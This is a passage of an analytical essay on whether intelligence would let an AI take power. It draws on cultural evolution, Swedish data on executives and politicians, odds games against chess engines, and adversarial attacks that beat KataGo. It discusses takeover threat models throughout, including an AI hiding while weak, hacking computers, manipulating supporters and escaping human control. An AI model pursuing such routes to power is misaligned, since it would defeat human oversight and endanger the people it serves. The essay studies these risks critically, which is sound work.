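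The case of the stranded explorers shows that a few clever people can't reinvent a culture in one winter, but reasoning may still have contributed much over the hundreds of generations in which Inuit ancestors invented the boots and snow houses. Levy grants that people need some intelligence to make innovations and keep the good ones, though he thinks innovations often come from luck and keeping the good ones may take little thought. *Beyond social learning* (2021), written by researchers in cultural evolution, warns that the field's emphasis on social learning may distract from other mechanisms that help explain why some species have culture at all.

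Evan MacLean (2016), who studies how animals think, separates two questions that the dispute tends to merge: how cumulative culture changed what humans can do collectively, and how humans became so cultural. Culture may explain the first, but it can't fully explain the second, because something about the individual brain lets a child absorb a culture that a chimpanzee can't. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes, surrounded by human language and tools, and none has learned to talk or taken part in human science.

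*Limits to Learning*, another LessWrong post inspired by Henrich, goes too far in calling the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none". The post treats the drive to imitate as separate from intelligence, but following an explanation or seeing which parts of a demonstration matter is a mental ability by any ordinary standard. The evidence suggests that human power depends on both able minds and a large cultural inheritance, and that either achieves little without the other. The first step of the second-species argument is therefore half right, because superior cognitive abilities were necessary for human dominance but were not enough for most of our species' history.

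This matters most for predictions about a single AI slightly smarter than a person. Grace argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, because each person adds almost nothing to the total. The clever person can only buy a larger share of the same goods. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace thinks that anyone who expects one slightly superhuman machine to produce a better weapon is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

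She allows an exception for problems that depend on the best individual rather than on total effort. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, the first machine to solve a ten is only a little better than the best human but has surpassed all of human society at that task.

### A step that happens only once?

If culture gave humans their dominance over other animals, perhaps no future mind can gain a similar advantage over humans. Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), argues that two "zero-to-one" steps separate humans from chimpanzees. One was gaining a symbolic language that can express physics and biology. The other was gaining cumulative technology, which each generation improves. Later minds can extend this language and technology, but they can't take either step again. For example, someone who already predicts the motion of the planets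 accurately can only make slightly better predictions.

Vinding concludes that people would not be as helpless before a superintelligence as chimpanzees are before people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already have sciences of mind, economics and game theory that would apply to minds much more capable than their own. Vinding also thinks that a mistaken story about human brains makes a sudden takeoff by a single AI look more likely than it is.

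The argument gives good reason to doubt that a better brain alone would repeat the human leap, but it has two weaknesses as a reassurance about power. First, people can understand an opponent in general terms and still lose to it. Second, differences of degree can decide wars. Societies with language, trade and metalworking have lost to others that had more ships and better guns.

The other weakness is that a zero-to-one step is easy to recognise only afterwards. Before language existed, no animal could have identified it as the ability it lacked. Commenters on the chimpanzee post suggested that the next such step might be the ability to copy oneself exactly, or not to die. Others replied that a creature either accumulates culture or doesn't, so machines could differ from people only in speed. The history of apes can't settle this, but a large enough difference in speed might decide a contest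 on its own.

### Machines with a culture

Today's language models are more like Bob than Alice, because they get most of their abilities from training on much of what people have written. One commenter on the chimpanzee post observed that a modern model built in 1950, with no internet to learn from, might not have been able to do much. Grace's best guess is that AI will easily surpass people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the cultural account of human success implies that AI is more formidable than a comparison of individual minds would suggest.

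Written text contains only part of the knowledge that people inherit. The owner of a factory benefits from the thinking of the people who built it, even if nobody wrote that thinking down, and people learn many skills by working beside someone who has them. Levy raises the possibility that some practical knowledge can't be put into statements. Watching others may not be enough to learn it, since Burke and Wills had watched people prepare nardoo, an edible fern, and still missed a step. Machines with robot bodies or access to workplaces could learn some of this knowledge as people do, depending on what access people give them.

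Machines also have an advantage in passing on what they learn. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years and starts afresh with every student, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in minutes without losing anything. In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes α zero, so even a tiny population loses no skill. But it also makes β zero, so average skill doesn't rise either, because improvement in the formula comes from lucky variations among imperfect copies. A society of identical machines would have to get new ideas from deliberate search or from contact with the world.

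Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AI systems having a cumulative culture, and thinks they could improve the process itself, for instance by testing many cultural variants in simulation. The result would be a "cultural ratchet", in which each improvement makes the next one easier. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem was a little like this, because agents built on a result that other agents had found days earlier, though people decided which results to pass on.

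*Limits to Learning* objects that machines can't escape the slow part of cultural evolution, which is finding out what works. A program could master Go in days because it could play unlimited games against itself. The real world doesn't offer unlimited practice, so the post concludes that an AI would have to learn to take over the world by trying and conspicuously failing. This is a fair objection to the idea that a machine could deduce everything from first principles. It is less convincing about takeover, because an AI could practise many of the skills it would need, such as programming, negotiating or running a company, while doing ordinary work.

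Levy is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that groups reason better when their members disagree, so AI systems would want to keep people around as a source of different views. But AI systems might get enough variety from machines trained in different ways, and Levy partly concedes this by admitting that they might simulate it. Even if he is right, this motive would protect people's lives and research but would not leave them in control, so their position would be similar to that of gorillas in a well-run reserve.

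His stronger point is that innovations spread, even between hostile groups, so people could adopt much of what machines discovered. Chimpanzees gained nothing from the invention of writing because they can't read, but people can use a new drug or a better engine no matter who designed it. Grace similarly expects AI systems to sell their work into a shared pool of innovations, as most human workers do, rather than build up a private one.

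The gorilla problem therefore applies best to a large population of AI systems that accumulate knowledge together, faster than people can absorb it, and keep it to themselves. The history of humans and apes does not rule this out, and it shows that a species can gain control of a planet even though none of its members could do so alone. It gives much less support to the idea that one machine would dominate simply by being cleverer than any person. The comparison fits poorly for a government or company that commands AI, because its rivals would be other human organisations that can read the same books and build their own machines.

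## Why do the most intelligent people and organisations not rule the world?

If intelligence generally brought power, the most intelligent people should hold most of it. Grace raises this objection in her list of gaps in the case for catastrophe from AI. She observes that the big differences in power between people don't seem to come from intelligence, and that Mensa, a society for people with very high IQ scores, is not a major force in the world. Researchers can test these impressions against records from Sweden and Finland. For decades both countries gave most young men an intelligence test as part of military service, and researchers have since matched the scores to the men's later careers.

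### Chief executives, politicians and top earners

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by the economists Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, studied 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. At 18, each man took an intelligence test covering reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist interviewed him and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Between 2004 and 2010, about 26,000 of these men ran a company, and 148 ran one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median chief executive of these large companies had scored higher than 83 per cent of the men on the intelligence test and 92 per cent in the interview, and was taller than 74 per cent.

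The men who ran large Swedish companies were clever but seldom exceptional. On average they scored slightly below doctors and about level with engineers. About 17 per cent of them came from the top 4 per cent of scorers, so a man in that top group was about four times as likely as the average man to run a large company. His chance of doing so was still only about 1 in 2,000. Since only about 2 per cent of people have IQs above 130, no more than about 17 per cent of these company heads can have had one, whereas a commenter on Grace's essay guessed that most very high earners do.

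Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same military tests to study elected office. On a scale from 1 to 9, Swedish men averaged 5.1. Candidates who failed to win a seat on a local council averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The average member of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 80 per cent of men. Family background explains only a small part of this, because councillors' advantage over their own siblings was 70 per cent as large as their advantage over the population. In Sweden, the difference between representatives and voters is substantial and grows with the importance of the office, whereas Grace calls the difference between representatives and voters in general a "slightly shifted curve".

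Results for income are less consistent. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) followed 59,000 Swedish men and found a strong link between test scores and pay overall. Above about €60,000 a year, however, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found no such plateau in Finnish records, where average scores kept rising with income, and rose faster near the top. Terviö calls the difference a mystery, but suggests that the two countries may classify business owners' income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden may have made less effort on the test.

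Even a real plateau would not mean that extra intelligence stops raising income. Keuschnigg and his co-authors report the average score of men at each income, whereas the value of intelligence depends on the average income of men at each score. When Terviö plotted the Finnish data the second way, income rose with ability over the whole range. The most robust finding is that the most successful men in all these studies were on average roughly one standard deviation above the mean in ability, a level that about one man in six reaches.

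### What else brings power

Adams and her co-authors' data also show roughly how much other qualities count. The interview rating had a weight of 58 per cent in predicting which men became chief executives, compared with 31 per cent for the intelligence test and 12 per cent for height. By this measure, an extra centimetre of height mattered about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. Even together, the three traits leave most of the outcome unexplained. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of them than the median head of a large company. These executives earned about 12 times as much as other men, and the traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium.

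Perhaps many gifted people don't want the job. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the cleverest workers may find that the money doesn't justify the pressure and uncertainty. Their paper expresses more doubt about this explanation. About 18,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief already worked in corporate management, more than 100 for every man who ran a large company. It is hard to believe nearly all of them had decided against promotion. The paper suggests that connections made early in life, or a lucky internship, can put someone ahead of an abler rival. According to a University of Amsterdam news release (2023) on the plateau study, luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment someone is born into.

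Power over other people also usually depends on their consent. In Sweden, anyone who wants to hold office has to join a party or found one, and the party decides the order of its candidate list. Parties tend to put more capable candidates nearer the top, but they also have to trust those candidates. Grace expects a lack of trust to be a serious handicap for AI systems, because people don't understand them well enough to know how they will behave. An AI may also be unable to own property or vote, and its earnings may go to its owners.

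Grace also argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it to make decisions about the world should bring at least as much success as displaying it. Yet writers and comedians can become very successful by displaying their intelligence, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make such decisions, less often become rich and famous. She concedes that this may only reflect which professions happen to give huge rewards to a few winners. The concession seems necessary, since an engineer's employer may collect most of the value of a good design.

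She separates two theories about how power grows, using two imaginary rivals, Charlotte and David. In the first, Charlotte starts with more control than David, and her share increases over time. In the second, Charlotte is more intelligent, and her share increases even though David starts with more of everything else. The claim that a lone AI with no money or legal rights could overpower humanity depends on the second theory, which Grace knows of no good reason to believe. A government or company that commands AI could rely on something much closer to the first, because it already has money, allies and legal authority.

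### Is the human range too narrow?

The main reply to all this evidence is that it compares people who are too similar in intelligence. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who plays best, because nearly all are tall. Statisticians use the term "restriction of range" for this problem, in which a cause can look weak in a group whose members hardly differ in it. If the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and a person is far larger than the gaps between people, differences in power among people may be a poor guide to how much power a superintelligence could gain.

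The Swedish figures allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Heads of large companies were about 1 in 8,600 men. If they were the most successful men at climbing the corporate ladder, they were nearly four standard deviations above average in success, but only about one above average in intelligence. With normal distributions, this implies a correlation *r* of about 0.25 between the two. Suppose intelligence varied *u* times as much as it does among people, while each extra unit of it brought the same benefit as before. The correlation would then become

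*ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

If intelligence varied ten times as much (*u* = 10), the correlation would rise from 0.25 to 0.93. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with intelligence almost entirely determining outcomes between minds that differ much more in intelligence.

Under the same assumptions, someone ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would on average be only 2.5 above average in success, a level that about 1 person in 160 reaches. That is enough for a good career, but far short of ruling the world. This estimate is unreliable because it extends a linear relationship far beyond the data. It is also unclear what ten standard deviations would mean for a machine, since intelligence tests only compare people with one another. Restriction of range is a good reason to discount the evidence from people, but it is not a reason to think that a larger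 gap would bring control. That depends on how much each further gain in intelligence helps.

Grace argues that the range of human ability is not narrow. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores against each other. She estimates that the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart. Based on guesses from a chess forum, she puts amateurs perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. She also notes that machines reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach world-champion level until 1997. If people were nearly identical in ability, machines should have passed through the human range much faster.

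Chess shows that people can differ greatly in a skill, but it compares the human range with the space below it, and the dispute is about the space above. Chess also gives the other side some support, because the best players beat the worst almost every time, so a large enough gap in the relevant skill does decide the contest. Chess champions don't run countries because politics requires other skills, and a rating reflects years of practice as well as talent. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how widely people differ in the skill of gaining power, and nobody has a good measure of that. For now, the evidence from people counts strongly against the idea that a machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest person would take control, but much less against the idea that a machine far beyond the human range would.

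Even if the human range were wide, the comparison would still be limited because a clever person has only one body and 24 hours in a day. No government could hire a thousand John von Neumanns, or run one of them at a hundred times normal speed, but the owner of an AI system can make as many copies as the available computers will run. Studies of conscripts can't measure how much advantage intelligence gives an owner who can copy it on that scale. Grace accepts that the total amount of mental work matters. She thinks AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

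### Companies and states

Grace argues that the usual case for AI takeover proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that companies will take over. Companies pursue goals that differ from humanity's, such as maximising revenue, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals that people would want it to have. Companies are also far more capable than any one person, and can do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner. By this reasoning, they should gradually take control of the future from humans. Most people think companies cause real problems, but few expect them to end human civilisation.

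A defender of the original argument could say that companies are not intelligent enough, don't pursue their goals consistently enough, or are made of people who can restrain them. Grace replies that the argument would then have to show that AI differs from companies in these ways, not only that it is more capable than a person and has the wrong goals.

In a brief reply to her essay on Twitter, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that humans "can't stack into superintelligent corps", and that if they could, people would indeed need to give those companies good values. He has a point about the quality of a company's thinking. A company can divide up the design of an airliner, but a new idea still has to occur to someone who works there, and employees can share what they know only by talking and writing. However, his reply raises the level of intelligence an AI would need to take over. If thousands of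 able people working together are not intelligent enough to be a threat, then intelligence alone shouldn't make an AI system a threat if it only matches a large company. Anyone who accepts the reply also has to explain why many copies of an AI would combine better than a company's employees do.

Companies are less intelligent than a superhuman AI would be, but their dependence on people seems a more important difference. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to the press, and they have to live in the world that their company helps to create. A company that set out to overthrow everyone else would need the help of many of its future victims. A company whose workers were AI systems might not have this restraint, whether the systems had aims of their own or obeyed the owner. The safety of human companies is therefore weak evidence that automated ones would be equally safe.

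States are a closer comparison because they do exercise control. Within its own territory, a working state can overpower any individual, however clever, and most companies. The East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army, was one exception. But no state has conquered the whole world, partly because each faces other states that can also raise armies, collect taxes and employ scientists. A single AI trying to take over would face these states too, so outwitting any one person would not be enough. A state that added a large AI workforce would start with roughly the same advantages as its strongest rivals, and would pull far ahead only if they could not soon do the same.

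## What do games against stronger machines show?

Chess programs have been too strong for any human for about twenty years, and games against them bear on two claims about superintelligence. The first is that people can be sure they would lose to it without knowing how. The second is that its intelligence would make up for a lack of money, weapons and allies.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

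Vinge once submitted a story about a character with superhuman intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to work out everything it would do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move.

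Yudkowsky added that we can predict the result of a game even when we can't predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to guess either player's moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose local friend is driving them to the airport can predict the destination but not the turns. A surprising move by a program that plays at random should make us more optimistic about beating it, but a surprising move by a strong player should make us more pessimistic, because the player has probably seen something we missed.

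People expect Kasparov to win at chess for three reasons: he wants to win, he has a long record of beating strong players, and the rules give both sides equal forces and a fixed set of moves. People who predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity assume that it has the goal, but they have no equivalent of the other two reasons. No machine has a record of taking over countries, and nobody knows whether a newcomer could win from its starting position in the world. If winning from there is impossible, a superintelligence would fail however capable it was.

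### What a rating gap means

Elo ratings turn a track record into a forecast. If *d* is the opponent's rating minus one's own, the expected score from a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

Against an opponent rated 400 points higher, the expected score is 1/11, or about 9 points from 100 games. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/101, or about 1 point from 100 games. Each further 400 points cuts the expected score roughly tenfold, but it never reaches zero. A player who is 600 points weaker should still get about 3 points from 100 games, so it is not very surprising that ChessBase's *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (2026) includes an upset between players almost 600 points apart.

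The formula is less trustworthy for very large gaps, where the weaker side's chances depend mostly on accidents that ratings don't measure. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100, compared with 3549 for the program Stockfish 14. The formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million, but titotal thinks the real chance is probably much lower, and about equal to the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

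Ratings also come from games in which both sides start with equal forces. An AI acting alone would start with weaker forces, so the closest comparison in chess is an odds game, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces.

### How much material can skill replace?

titotal played Stockfish at several handicaps. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With Stockfish missing both bishops, they won two of the first four. With Stockfish missing a rook, they lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one. At knight odds titotal lost every time.

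The winning method was to avoid bad mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, titotal began a queen-odds game with 39 points against Stockfish's 30. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, which raised the advantage from 30 to 50 per cent. The simpler position also gave Stockfish fewer chances to set traps. An extra rook helped much less because a rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won most of the material back.

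titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that there was no point in discussing the details of the fight. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers, their advantage in resources might be larger still.

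An advantage is only useful to someone who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of about international master strength (the title below grandmaster), 600 to a good club player, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even with an extra queen. Humanity's greater resources would similarly count for less if governments could not agree on how to use them.

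### Engines that train for the handicap

titotal's result depended on the choice of opponent. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the other side will find the best reply. A program that is a queen down loses against best play whatever it does, so it has little reason to prefer the moves that would give a human the most trouble.

Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have built versions that do look for such moves. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then trained new neural networks on handicap games against a program that imitates human play. The network always plays the side that is a piece down, so it learns how to play with a handicap and how people respond. Kaufman, who helps run the project, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed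 between 100,000 and about 500,000 games, and that the new networks were much stronger than contempt alone.

The third change was to the search, the part of the program that looks ahead. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that earlier versions played worse if they searched for too long. With ordinary search, Leela won 23 per cent of its queen-odds games against a fixed opponent when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 per cent at 800 and 25 per cent at 20,000. A deep search finds the correct answer to every trap, so the program stops setting traps that a human would have fallen into. Joshi's method searches the opponent's options briefly, then fixes how likely each reply is while it searches Leela's own moves more deeply. With this method, Leela won 37, 58 and 82 per cent of games at the same three settings.

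Leela's winning rate more than tripled when its approach to the handicap changed, even though the opponent, the missing queen and the search of 20,000 positions per move stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that the machine's approach to the handicap matters as well as its general strength.

The resulting style looks strange. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples of Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although this objectively worsens its position, and steering the game towards pawn structures that few people have ever played. A player on a chess forum suggested that these tricks would fail against other programs. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that avoiding exchanges makes sense for whichever side has less material, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

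### Leela against grandmasters

In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played 16 blitz games against Leela at knight odds, with three minutes per side plus two seconds per move. He won one game, drew two and lost 13 (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). This was better than the 4 per cent that other players from the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games against the same version. He then played a match at rook odds, expecting the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but lost 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

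People do much better when they have time to think. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat Leela at knight odds in a match of slow games in January 2025, before it had the new search. He won two games, drew five and lost one. Later that year, a tournament in Jerusalem tested rook odds in slow games, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares the results with blitz games against top grandmasters. A player's performance rating is the rating at which the Elo formula would predict exactly the results they got.

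| Opponents at rook odds | Average rating | Human's time | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Jerusalem players | 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The longer games lowered Leela's performance by about 600 points. Leela played at blitz speed in both settings, so the difference mostly reflects what people gain from extra time. Part of its superiority in blitz therefore comes from speed, and an opponent who can slow the contest down can recover much of that part. Even in slow games, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem did so with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

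From these results, the project estimates that a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would break even with Leela at rook odds in slow games, and one rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. The rook-odds estimate is based on only 31 games, many of them against teenagers whose official ratings were probably below their real strength.

In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a high enough online rating to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and at least nine international masters tried. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, succeeded. He won by 20 points to 14, despite a losing record on his first day. In a second challenge, which began in March,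 Leela played without either of its knights. Kaufman expected that only a player of about Xiong's strength could win that one too.

Casual online games probably make the chess engine Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of many such games, suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder challenge, while people who keep losing stay where they are. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. The analysis includes handicaps as large as a queen and two rooks, and people can beat Leela when the handicap is large enough. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat it after about nine attempts when it was missing both bishops and both knights. Leela had so few pieces that the commenter could check each of its possible moves for danger. A more skilled player needs options in order to use that skill, so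 defenders may gain more by limiting what an opponent can do than by adding to their own forces.

These games give some support to both sides of the argument about superintelligence. titotal was right that enough material beats any amount of skill, at least within the rules of chess. But it takes far more material than the experiment with Stockfish suggested. A decade ago, few players would have believed that a program could start without a rook and beat a top grandmaster. Estimates of how large an advantage people would need against an AI could be too low for the same reason, if they are based on systems that nobody has trained for the situation.

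### Blind spots in Go

The board game Go provides evidence in the other direction. Players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned to do this by repeatedly playing a copy of KataGo that did not change during training, and it learned only from its own side of the games.

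Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but it won 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, when about 64 are enough for superhuman play. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat to the ring until it is too late. The attack can still succeed when KataGo examines ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

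This result also shows a limit of the Elo system. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No three ratings can represent this cycle, because Elo ranks skill on a single scale.

Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on the same trick. Against a still later version, from May 2024, another adversary won 56 per cent even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
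- The researchers put KataGo and an adversary through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh adversary then won 81 per cent of games against the final version at 512 positions per move, although its training had used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender's.
- They built a professional-level Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and it had the same weakness.

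The defences helped a little, because the new adversaries won less often when KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes KataGo's mistake, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions that would reveal it.

These findings weaken the inference that a system much better than people on average is unbeatable by people. A superintelligence might also have blind spots that a less capable system could find. However, the adversaries needed a lot of practice against a fixed copy of KataGo, and they could query its neural network directly. An AI's developers could have such access before releasing it, but a government facing a rival state's AI probably would not. A machine that knew it might have weaknesses could also look for them first, though nine rounds of searching did not make KataGo safe.

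### Chance and hidden moves

In some games, extra skill can't help against a sensible opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each option at random with equal probability will, on average, win, draw and lose equally often whatever the other player does, so a superintelligence would do no better against them than a child would. People are bad at making up random sequences, but they can roll a die. As Lichess notes, a player can exploit someone who favours rock by playing paper more often, but then becomes predictable too. Leela takes a similar risk when it plays an objectively bad move because people tend to respond badly to that move.

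Choosing at random among one's options in this way is called a mixed strategy. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a strategy, possibly a mixed one, that guarantees it a certain average result against any opponent. For example, if an inspector rolls dice to pick the time of each visit to a data centre, even a brilliant opponent has no pattern to learn.

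The guarantee has two limits. A side that begins in a bad position may be able to guarantee only a bad result. People may also be unable to find the right strategy. Chess has one, but the game is so large that nobody has worked it out. Mixed strategies therefore protect people best in simple contests where they already know all the options.

Poker combines hidden cards with luck, so skill takes longer to show. Suppose one player wins an average of 5 chips per 100 hands, while luck typically moves the result by about 100 chips either way. The better player has only about a 52 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 hands, rising to about 69 per cent after 10,000 hands and 94 per cent after 100,000. Machines can still become superhuman at games with hidden information. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands.

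### How real conflict differs

In chess, both players know which moves are allowed. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a novice who can't imagine a chess program's next move knows it won't knock the board over. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. titotal grants that new technology, secret information and betrayal favour the more intelligent side. A mixed strategy doesn't protect against a weapon the defender has never thought of. But people can also make moves that games don't allow, such as cutting off an opponent's electricity or bombing its computers.

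Conflict can also be secret, whereas Leela's opponents know they are playing and can see every piece. A commenter on titotal's essay objected that a hostile AI would not announce itself while it was weak, so people might never get to use their extra queen. titotal's argument does depend on early discovery, and finding a hidden opponent is partly a contest of intelligence. But secrecy also hinders the AI, because it can't openly test its plan on the people it hopes to defeat.

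The lack of real-world practice, which *Limits to Learning* stressed, may be the most important difference. Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games online by December 2025, and their developers used the results to improve them. The human-like programs used in their training had learned from records of real games. No records exist of how governments respond to an attempted takeover by a machine. An early attempt might therefore be more like Stockfish playing without its queen than like the Leela of 2026.

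Luck also matters more in a single contest than in a series. Nakamura won his first game against Leela at knight odds, then won none of the next 15. Benjamin won his first two games and none of the remaining six. Leela played better in most of those later games, but a government or an AI that loses the first round of a real conflict may not get another chance.

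## Which abilities would turn thinking into power?

A chess program can far outplay any human and still have no power over anyone. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader version of this point in a review that Grace (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes on Bostrom's chapter about abilities. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, which gives elephants no control over mice. Answering him requires identifying the abilities that would give a machine power over people.

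### Lists of abilities

Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. The middle column of this table follows Grace's summary, and the last column gives one way each ability could lead to others.

| Ability | What it would provide | How it could lead to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | A more capable mind | The AI could give itself whatever skill it lacked |
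| Strategy | Plans that reach distant goals despite opposition | It would know which ability or resource to acquire first |
| Social manipulation | Supporters, and a way out of human control | Supporters could lend it money, computers and expertise |
| Hacking | Stolen computers and money, and a way to escape | More computers would let it run more copies and do more research |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and space transport | Better chips would speed up its thinking, and new products would sell |
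| Economic productivity | Money | Money buys chips, staff and influence |

In Bostrom's example of a takeover, the AI starts with the ability in the first row of the table and may use it to gain the others. But an AI could also start with a different ability, for example by earning enough money to pay for AI research.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any human expert would still lack the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own AI, could together match it. It is hard to test whether an AI meets this standard, because nobody can set one against the whole world. Researchers instead compare AI with individuals or small teams, so even a clearly superhuman result may fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

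Sotala calls the few skills that could be enough for a takeover or a catastrophe, such as biological warfare, "crucial capabilities". His list differs from Bostrom's partly because he mainly asks what could cause great damage. Biological warfare could bring a major strategic advantage but not, by itself, a decisive one.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a LessWrong post by benwr, proposes a third approach, which is to watch for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, meaning those that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent would need to predict what people and organisations will do, persuade people, build coalitions, and gather resources over years while adjusting its plans. Benwr expects outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen to have these skills. The agent could be bad at many other things, such as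 solving a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay a person to do them.

One commenter objected that people will have AI helpers too, so the standard an agent has to meet will keep rising, and perhaps no agent will ever meet it. benwr agreed that this was possible but doubted that people could rely on it, since an AI could use most of the same aids. Another commenter pointed out that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money would achieve little. benwr replied that such an agent would not count as strategically superhuman, because the definition includes the resources needed to act. That answer makes the definition nearly circular, because if an agent counts only when it can already out-manoeuvre the best human groups in practice, saying that it would be powerful adds little.

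According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, such lists should help predict which levels of mental ability would lead to which abilities in the world. A useful list therefore has to name abilities that people can measure before they become dangerous, and show which would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, alone or in combination. Strategic superiority in benwr's sense might well be enough, but it is very hard to measure. Hacking and persuasion are much easier to measure, but neither looks sufficient alone, because people can disconnect a computer that an intruder controls, and supporters can change their minds. The two would be more dangerous together, because loyal human helpers could keep the hacked computers running.

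### Hacking

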